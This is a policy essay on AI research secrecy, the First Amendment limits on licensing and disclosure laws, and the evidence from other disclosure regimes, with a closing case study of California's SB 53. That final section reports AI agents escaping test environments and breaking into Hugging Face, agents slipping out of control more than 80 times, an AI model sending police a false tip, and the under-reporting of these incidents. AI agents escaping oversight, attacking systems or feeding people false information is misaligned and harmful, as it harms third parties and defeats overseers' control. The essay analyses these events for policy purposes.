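Supporters of secrecy often point to graphite. In 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could help sustain a chain reaction in a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Later historians have questioned this, because at least one German physicist worked out that impurities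 had spoiled the measurement, and the army may have rejected graphite over the cost of purifying it. The case is good evidence that withholding a measurement can matter, though how much it mattered here is uncertain.

The usual reply to rediscovery is that even a short delay can be useful. Its value depends on the size of the advance and how soon others would find it. If ordinary progress cuts the computing needed by a factor of three each year, then a method that cuts it by a factor of *f* is worth:

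months of ordinary progress = 12 × ln *f* / ln 3

If the computing needed falls threefold each year, a method that halves it is equivalent to about 7.6 months of progress. If Alder published such a method, its rivals would gain that much at once. If Alder kept it secret and rivals found their own version after four months, they would have gone without the gain for only four months. Keeping ten methods secret would not multiply the delay by ten, because rivals can look for all ten at the same time. Progress may also be faster than threefold a year now that AI does part of the research, and the same method would then be equivalent to fewer months.

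How useful a four-month delay is depends on what people do with it. Software makers could repair many flaws in that time, but a government could hardly write a law. The delay is also less useful if nobody outside the lab knows about the method, because the people at risk won't know what to prepare for. Officials who withhold a paper would need to warn them, perhaps without describing the method.

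Rediscovery matters much less when a paper's likely readers could not have made the discovery themselves. A new way to train the largest models is useful mainly to the few companies that can afford to train them, and those companies employ the people most likely to find it on their own. A cheap recipe for removing the safeguards from an open-weight model would help thousands of people with modest skills, most of whom would never have worked it out. Withholding the recipe could delay them for years if no one else published it. Paper review is therefore likely to be more effective against misuse by amateurs than against competition between labs.

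AI could erode this advantage too, because keeping the paper secret achieves little if an amateur can ask a model to work out the recipe. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that wider limits on research would be far less effective if they applied to human researchers while AI systems could do the same work.

### Is the delay worth the cost?

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, argues for withholding research. If a few labs are much less careful than the others, open publication helps the careless labs catch up, and careful labs may then cut corners to stay ahead. A lab can also publish a withheld paper later, but it can't undo publication. Wasil and colleagues accept that a lead is worth protecting only if the leading labs are reasonably responsible. Outsiders can't easily check this, especially when labs keep their own weaknesses secret.

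The option to publish later is also worth less than it seems. In 1946, after the war had ended and the plutonium story was largely public, the president of the American Physical Society still wanted the *Physical Review*'s editor to check "every possible way" because of what he called "spy scare hysteria". Officials may face an inquiry if they release a harmful paper, but are unlikely to face consequences for withholding a useful one. It would help to set a fixed limit of, say, six months, after which the author could publish unless the reviewers gave new reasons to hold the paper.

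Withholding research also hinders safety work, because outside researchers can't find mistakes, repeat experiments or develop defences if they haven't seen the research. Safety research is often hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train AI from human judgments of its behaviour, partly as a step toward safer systems. The same approach later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. A strict reviewer might have blocked that paper, and the field would have lost one of its main tools for making models refuse harmful requests.

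Sharing papers privately would recover some of the loss. Szilard's plan relied on circulating manuscripts among trusted laboratories, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that labs store time-stamped findings in private archives so that researchers can later prove they were first. Credit matters most to young scientists, who need publications to get jobs. Szilard proposed extra pay for physicists who were not yet well known and agreed to keep their work secret. But private circulation has to include the right people and exclude everyone else, and the plan for the bird flu papers failed on this point. For example, the person with the best chance of finding a flaw in Alder's method might be a university safety researcher in another country who would fail a security check.

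The case for compulsory review of all AI papers looks weak. Reviewers would miss important papers and flag many harmless ones, and the large labs already keep their most valuable training methods to themselves. A law would mostly affect universities and companies that choose to publish, which do much of the work that outsiders can check. The case is stronger for a short, voluntary review of papers that would give many people a dangerous ability they could not develop alone. The large labs' internal reviews need a way to get safety findings published even when the company would prefer to withhold them.

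## Would American courts allow it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and it protects companies as well as people. A lab could use it to challenge compelled speech, where the government makes the lab say something, or a prior restraint, where the government stops the lab from publishing. Courts are far more hostile to prior restraints, so requiring labs to get papers approved carries a great deal of legal risk, and requiring them only to file an address carries little.

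The result often depends on which test the judge applies. The table lists the main tests, from easiest to hardest for a government to pass.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| **Zauderer review** | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome |
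| **Intermediate scrutiny** | Other rules on commercial speech, and rules that affect speech whatever its content | The rule advances an important interest without going much further than it needs to |
| **Strict scrutiny** | Most rules that depend on what somebody says | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| **Pentagon Papers test** | Orders that stop the publication of particular information | Publication will surely do direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

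### Filing basic facts

New York's disclosure statement is the easiest requirement to defend. It lists names, addresses and owners, which companies routinely give to governments, and contains no opinions. A lab could call it compelled speech, but a court would probably apply Zauderer review or something milder. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has upheld a registration requirement for a firm that sold futures-trading software, in a case that Mark and Scher cite.

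The list of owners might prompt a claim that it violates freedom of association. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to disclose their largest donors to the state in confidence. The justices worried that fear of exposure would stop people from supporting unpopular causes. New York's list would probably survive such a claim, because owning 5 percent of an AI lab is usually an investment rather than a statement of belief.

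A fuller register that included details of training methods would contain trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to handing over test data to register its products. The Supreme Court let the government collect the data, but held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret. A legislature can therefore require labs to file trade secrets, as long as officials keep them confidential.

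### Publishing risk reports

California, New York and Illinois also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The compelled-speech objection to these duties is serious.

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts usually relied on this ruling to uphold factual disclosure requirements until 2018. That year the Court struck down a California law requiring notices in crisis pregnancy centres, which counsel women against abortion. It held that the Zauderer standard did not apply because abortion was a controversial subject.

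The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, has since taken the idea further. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because companies would have to give opinions about what was harmful. The court applied strict scrutiny even though companies would have submitted the assessments to the state in confidence. Confidential filing is therefore not a complete defence for the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

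An AI risk report looks similar to those assessments. Whether a model could contribute to fifty deaths is a judgment on which experts disagree, unlike a fact such as its release date. Courts have also blocked cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disputed the danger.

The states can reasonably reply that their laws let developers choose their own tests and thresholds and reach their own conclusions, and that the largest labs already published much of this voluntarily. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose policies they already had. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgments and to connect each disclosure to a product that people might buy. A summary of how a lab uses an unreleased model is hard to connect to a product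 because the lab isn't selling the model. Such summaries are among the reports that officials most need, but they may be harder to defend in court than reports that customers see.

### The lawsuits so far

No company seems to have sued over California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The closest test is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data.

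In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people compare models on the market, but he declined to use Zauderer review because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found it too early to say whether California required more than it needed, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". California told the Ninth Circuit that the law served an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI asked the court on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and the court had not decided by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

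The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). If the court treated AI the same way, California could require a lab to disclose how much computing it used but might struggle to require an assessment of the danger of its research.

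New York's AI law may be easier to defend. Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reports that a federal judge there threw out X's challenge to a state law on disclosing content-moderation policies. A lab that wanted to challenge the state AI laws would therefore do better to start in California.

It might also have help from the federal government. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI in areas such as lending and hiring, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI also argued that the law was too vague and that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Labs could try both arguments against New York, whose duties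 also depend on words like "materially". Colorado's attorney general reportedly agreed to a suspension before the law took effect (FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*), so the case had not produced a useful precedent by then.

### Waiting before releasing a model

A compulsory wait is a prior restraint only if releasing a model is speech. Most of the argument about this goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley in the 1990s. He wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish both its source code, the version programmers write and read, and a paper describing it. Export rules treated encryption as a weapon, so he needed a licence from the State Department, which refused.

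Bernstein sued and won. The Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper court review. The judges expressed no view on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion has been very influential despite having no legal force.

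Mark and Scher use *Bernstein* to argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable code and discuss with one another, but probably not weights, which nobody reads. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect. The court left that question open, so the comparison, though plausible, has less legal authority than they suggest.

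Rozenshtein reaches the same conclusion about weights. In 2000 another appeals court protected source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming. Rozenshtein argues that being expressive in this sense can't be enough for First Amendment protection, using an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make a padlock speech. Otherwise the First Amendment would cover every object anyone could learn from. Rozenshtein also considers whether weights deserve protection as scientific data, but answers that people mainly use them to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

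Opponents of pre-release review think this misses what a language model is for. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro calls models "information products" and compares them to software, publishing or speech. Castro argues that the government should punish fraud or other harm after it happens, as it does with books, rather than license the product beforehand. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that a model represents its developer's views and choices.

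A better argument, I think, concerns the people who use models.

TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that the public has a right to receive what models produce. Rozenshtein partly agrees, saying that the government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code. But most people use models that run on a company's servers, so a rule against publishing weights would still leave them plenty of models to use. By the same reasoning, a rule that delayed a hosted model could be easier to challenge in court than one that delayed an open-weight release.

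American courts have barely begun to consider whether AI outputs are protected speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that outputs are not speech because a model has no intentions, and one of the first judges to consider the question was also sceptical that they are speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to write, and advise legislators to assume a high level of protection.

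### What a licensing system needs

Even if releasing a model is speech, courts could uphold a requirement to submit it for review first. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland agreed that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the board could take too long and because a cinema owner who disagreed with a ban had to sue and prove that the film was protected speech.

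The Court allowed film licensing but required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case. The judge also had to rule promptly. Mark and Scher derive four safeguards from this and later cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The informal vetting of summer 2026 had no published standards or deadlines, so it would probably fail in court, but a lab would have to be willing to sue the officials whose goodwill it needed.

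A rule that does not depend on content may not need all these safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit system for large park events because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. Officials had up to 28 days to decide on an application. A waiting period for every model above a computing threshold is similar. Refusing approval because a model explains how to make a pathogen is harder to call neutral, and a court might apply strict scrutiny.

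Governments rarely pass strict scrutiny, but Mark and Scher think the US government could in this case. They rely on a 2010 case about a group that wanted to teach two organisations on the government's terrorist list how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Supreme Court let the government forbid the teaching without proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect the reasoning to apply better to biological weapons than to a model escaping human control, which some judges may find too speculative. They also acknowledge that training a model to pass a safety test could change what it says on other subjects, which a lab could call censorship.

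### Needing approval to publish research

A research paper is clearly speech, so a lab or university could challenge review of its papers without having to show that model weights are speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" for a court to block it, and later courts have often used his words as the test.

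The government came closest to meeting this standard in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Robert Warren stopped publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. About six months later, with an appeal pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published the article.

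*United States v. Progressive* is the best precedent for compulsory paper review, but it is only one trial judge's temporary order, and no higher court ruled on it. The judge also had decades of evidence about what hydrogen bombs do. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint and would face the Pentagon Papers test. They found no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. They expect research at a company to get some protection, though perhaps somewhat less than research at a university.

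The government has more power over people who agree to pre-publication review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let it take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without the clearance he had promised to get, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. Officials could ask researchers who see classified hacking tests for a similar promise, but they could not impose it on everyone else in the field.

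### Authority from Congress

An agency also needs a law that authorizes what it wants to do. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court also told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

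Mark and Scher find no existing law that would let an agency approve model releases or classify AI research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can write standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. That might support a duty to report large training runs, but Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence, and the act has no provision for keeping a product off the market.

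The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 shows the difficulty of relying on existing law. The Commerce Department used its power over exports, which covers giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this fits a foreign employee who handles the weights but fits a customer much less well, because the customer receives only answers and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

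Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the export law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June, a week after the suit (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). That may have left the court with little to decide. Export rules would be even less useful against an open-weight release that had already happened, because they exempt widely available software.

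A new law would not be enough if the agency then took a year to write its rules. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a draft rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final White House review can take another 90 days, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting drafting. A new reporting form needs separate approval, and the steps they list for it add up to 268 days. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this. State registers avoid the federal process because their powers come from state legislatures.

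### Two draft rules

Suppose Congress passed this rule on open-weight models:

> A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must notify the Commerce Department and give it access to the model 30 days before publishing the weights. The developer may then publish unless a federal court orders otherwise. To get an order, the department must prove that publication would make mass casualties materially more likely than already available models do.

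The rule would probably survive. Congress would have given the department explicit authority, so the major questions doctrine would not block it. If weights are not speech, the government would need little more than a rational reason for the delay. If they are speech, courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, because the wait depends on computing power and not on the content of the model's output. The developer could still sell access to the model and publish its paper and code during the wait. The rule also has Freedman's main safeguards, because the wait is short and the government must go to court and prove its case.

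A lab would look for places where the rule was too broad. If the rule applied to altered copies of models that were already public, thousands of hobbyists and university researchers might have to wait 30 days to share small changes. Congress could fix that with an exemption. A lab could also argue that the court order, unlike the wait, depends on what the model can tell people. The department should expect strict scrutiny of an order based on pathogen instructions and bring test results strong enough to meet that standard.

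The second rule covers papers:

> Nobody may publish a training method that at least halves the computing needed to train a frontier model until the Commerce Department approves the paper.

This rule would probably fail. It restricts papers based on their content, sets no deadline, and makes the author wait for permission even if the government's case is weak. Adding a 30-day limit and a court hearing would fix the procedural faults, but the department would still have to justify stopping the paper. If Alder's December paper described such a method, a judge would struggle to call the harm direct or immediate, because a rival would first have to read the paper, find enough chips, and train and release a model, which someone would then have to misuse.

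The government would have a better chance if it sought a single court order against publishing instructions for removing the safeguards from a particular open-weight model, and its own tests had shown that the altered model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Because the weights would already be public and few steps would remain, the danger would be closer to the one that persuaded Judge Warren. The government would also have to get the order before anyone else posted the instructions.

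## Does a duty to disclose change how organisations behave?

Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose than a duty to get permission. But a duty to disclose doesn't forbid anything, so it can only make a lab more careful indirectly.

### How disclosure could deter

One way a duty to disclose can change behaviour is by raising the chance of detection. If Alder has to say how much computing it will use, officials can compare its answer with its cloud bills, its publications and what its staff tell them. Staff are especially useful because outsiders rarely know which questions to ask. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

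A duty to disclose also creates the offence of false filing, which is easy to prove. To punish Alder for testing a model carelessly, a state would need experts to testify about what a careful lab would have done, and Alder would hire its own experts to disagree. To punish it for a false filing, the state would need only the filing and evidence of the truth. American prosecutors charged the gangster Al Capone with tax evasion in 1931 for much the same reason, and he went to prison. A vague entry, however, is hard to prove false.

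If the information is public, other people can put pressure on the lab. Customers can leave, investors can sell, insurers can raise their prices, and researchers can work somewhere else.

A duty to disclose can change a lab's behaviour even if nobody outside the company reads the filing, because someone at the lab has to sign it, and a cautious person will question the engineers first. Since 2002, the chief executives of American listed companies have had to certify their accounts personally, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A similar requirement for AI risk reports might lead an executive to discover, for example, that nobody had checked the test network for months.

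### When does it pay to break the rules?

The basic theory comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters an organisation that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the total cost of being caught and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule.

New York's registration fine comes to $365,000 for a full year. That is about 0.07 percent of the smallest revenue the law covers, and Alder earns the amount of the fine in about an hour and a half. The FRONTIER Act's fine would come to $3.65 million a year.

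These fines are small, but by not filing Alder would save only a few hours of a lawyer's time and, at least for a while, its share of the office's costs. The chance of detection is close to 100 percent, because the office publishes a list of companies that have filed and the law applies to only a handful of well-known developers, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* points out. The fine is probably large enough to make Alder disclose its address, but it is a weaker deterrent against a false answer that nobody checks. If the chance of detection were 10 percent, the expected fine for a year would be only $36,500.

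New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first breach of the RAISE Act's main duties and up to $3 million for later ones. Knowingly filing a false document with a public office can also be a crime in the state.

Deterring dangerous work is much harder than getting a company to file a form. Suppose Alder could release a product earlier and earn an extra $50 million by testing its hacking agents on a badly isolated network. The law requires Alder to report the test but does not forbid it. Alder can drop the plan and gain nothing, run the test and report it, or run the test and hide it.

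| | Gain if Alder reports it | Expected gain if Alder hides it | Best choice for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody reacts to the report; hiding carries a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine** | $50 million | $49.9 million | Go ahead and report it |
| **Customers react, costing Alder $80 million; hiding carries the same risk** | Loses $30 million | $49.9 million | Go ahead and hide it |
| **Customers react in the same way; hiding carries a 60 percent chance of a $100 million loss** | Loses $30 million | Loses $10 million | Drop the plan |

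Disclosure changes Alder's plan only if people react to the report and hiding it is also risky. If legislators make the reports more embarrassing without improving enforcement, they give labs a stronger reason to hide what they should report. A $1 million fine, the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53, would not be enough to change Alder's plan even if Alder were certain to be caught. Most of the $100 million would have to come from lawsuits and lost business.

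Real companies are less calculating than this. Many employees obey the law because it is the law, and some would refuse to hide a dangerous test whatever the gain. Managers also often guess their chance of being caught. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime, found much better evidence that people respond to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of punishment. If the same is true of companies, hiring investigators might deter concealment more than raising fines would.

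### Pollution from factories

The best-known disclosure law is probably the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The law requires factories above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but it doesn't require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

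Toxic chemical releases reported to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory fell by roughly 45 percent between 1988 and 1995, by the agency's count. Investors seem to have been part of the reason. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

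The 45 percent figure is still not a good estimate of what disclosure achieved. The law covered whole industries, leaving no similar factories outside it for comparison. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and many companies joined a voluntary EPA programme to cut emissions.

Some of the reported fall may not be real. Factories report their own releases and can estimate them instead of measuring. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with data from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported falls did not always appear there. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) found that up to 40 percent of the apparent reduction in Massachusetts could be due to factories dropping below the reporting threshold. A factory that uses slightly less of a chemical than the threshold no longer has to report it,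 so its releases vanish from the figures even if they have barely changed. An AI lab that stopped a training run just below the computing threshold would disappear from the records in the same way.

### Medical trials

Researchers who register a clinical trial say in advance what they will measure. Without registration, a team testing a heart drug could measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and cholesterol, and then present whichever improved as the main result.

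*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease, which researchers might once have presented as the main result.

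The change is large, but registration may not explain all of it. Because every trial after 2000 was registered, the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes at about the same time. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit.

Getting researchers to register trials and getting them to report results proved to be quite different problems. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon refuse to publish unregistered trials. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of trials on the main American register rose by 73 percent in those months, as the deadline passed.

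US law also requires researchers to post the results of many trials within a year, with fines of more than $10,000 a day for failing to do so. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Researchers had posted results for 64 percent of the trials, and on time for 41 percent. Compliance was not improving, and the government had not yet fined anybody. The journals had no power to fine researchers, but they were willing to withhold publication, which researchers badly wanted.

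Drug companies complied more often than universities did, probably because they employ people to meet such deadlines. Large AI labs have lawyers for this too, so they will probably file on time, but their filings may not contain anything useful.

### Mine safety

The evidence from mining is stronger because researchers had a comparison group. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. That July, Congress required companies that file financial reports with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in them. The mine regulator already published these records on its website, so the law mainly changed where people would see them.

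Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file accounts. In the mines covered by the new rule, safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the others. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so they could have reported fewer without making the mines safer. But government inspectors issue the citations, and those fell by a similar amount. Output per worker also fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies were spending time on safety.

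The two groups of mines may have differed in other ways, such as how closely inspectors watched them after the disaster. Even so, merely moving public information into a document that directors sign and investors read made a measurable difference.

### Who could use the information?

In each of these cases, disclosure seems to have worked best when somebody could understand the information and act on it. An investor can compare one company's toxic releases with another's, and a journal editor can reject a paper. Nobody is likely to cancel a contract with Alder because of where its offices are, so New York's form will probably not create public pressure that affects Alder's research.

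The risk reports that the states require have more potential, but customers will struggle to compare them because each lab chooses its own tests. If one model passed 90 percent of its developer's safety tests and another passed 80 percent, a hospital cannot tell which is safer, since the second developer may have set harder tests. A few common measures would help, such as the number of times agents got out of a test environment per million hours of testing. A lab that files accounts with the securities regulator could include the figure in them, as mining companies do with safety data.

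Officials can also act on information, even if the public never sees it. The confidential quarterly summaries could therefore be useful, but only if officials read them and are willing to ask questions.

### California's first year

SB 53, in force since January, grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose more about their safety practices and outsiders would check what they said. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. It would therefore be unfair to judge the law only by how much it changed labs' behaviour in its first year.

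Compliance with the law's publication requirement began smoothly. Anthropic published its safety framework on 19 December 2025, according to its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). But the requirement was not very demanding. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". Brookings, a Washington think tank, also notes that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. A framework that a company would have published anyway is not evidence that the law changed anything.

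The law could still stop companies from going back on their promises. A lab under commercial pressure can quietly abandon a voluntary promise, but SB 53 requires it to publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument that the law keeps companies to their promises seems reasonable, but it is hard to test because nobody knows which promises they would have broken without it.

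Critics were more concerned about what the frameworks can leave out. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It argued that the principles called for verified compliance, while the law required companies only to disclose what they intended to do. The analysis came out in the law's second week, so it assessed the text, not how companies behaved under it.

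Companies send incident reports and summaries of internal risk confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries of incidents from January 2027. Until then, the public can't tell whether companies have reported many serious incidents or none.

### The Hugging Face attack

The clearest test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). But the attack did not trigger the law, because the state concluded that it fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

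OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 may not be why Anthropic and Meta did so. They may have felt it was safer to admit a problem once a rival had, or they may have found their own breakouts only because the attack made them look.

OpenAI changed its behaviour too, halting some training and starting to tighten its tests and monitoring, according to a CNN story carried by KION. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the company also rewrote its safety framework. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, by extending the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to watch only for conduct that could get past another organisation's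 security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

Publicity probably did more than any filing to bring about these changes. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, and Alabama's then issued a subpoena. California opened its own investigation. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been building an AI accountability programme since at least February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

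On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of those incidents. If that is right, voluntary disclosure left out about two thirds of them, and direct questions from investigators with the power to demand documents got more out of the company than publicity had. The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), so the state apparently did not get everything it wanted. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

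The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. As of early December, the state seems not to have announced any penalty under SB 53. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI allegedly kept from the public, the two defendants would together owe about $265,000. If it counted one for each person misled, and a million people were misled, they would together owe $5 billion.

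Part of the case depends on what OpenAI said about itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Once a company describes its safeguards publicly, a prosecutor can compare the description with what happened. A law that requires more detailed descriptions would give prosecutors more claims to check.

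The complaint also points to a limit of reporting duties, which deter carelessness only if somebody is likely to notice an incident. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

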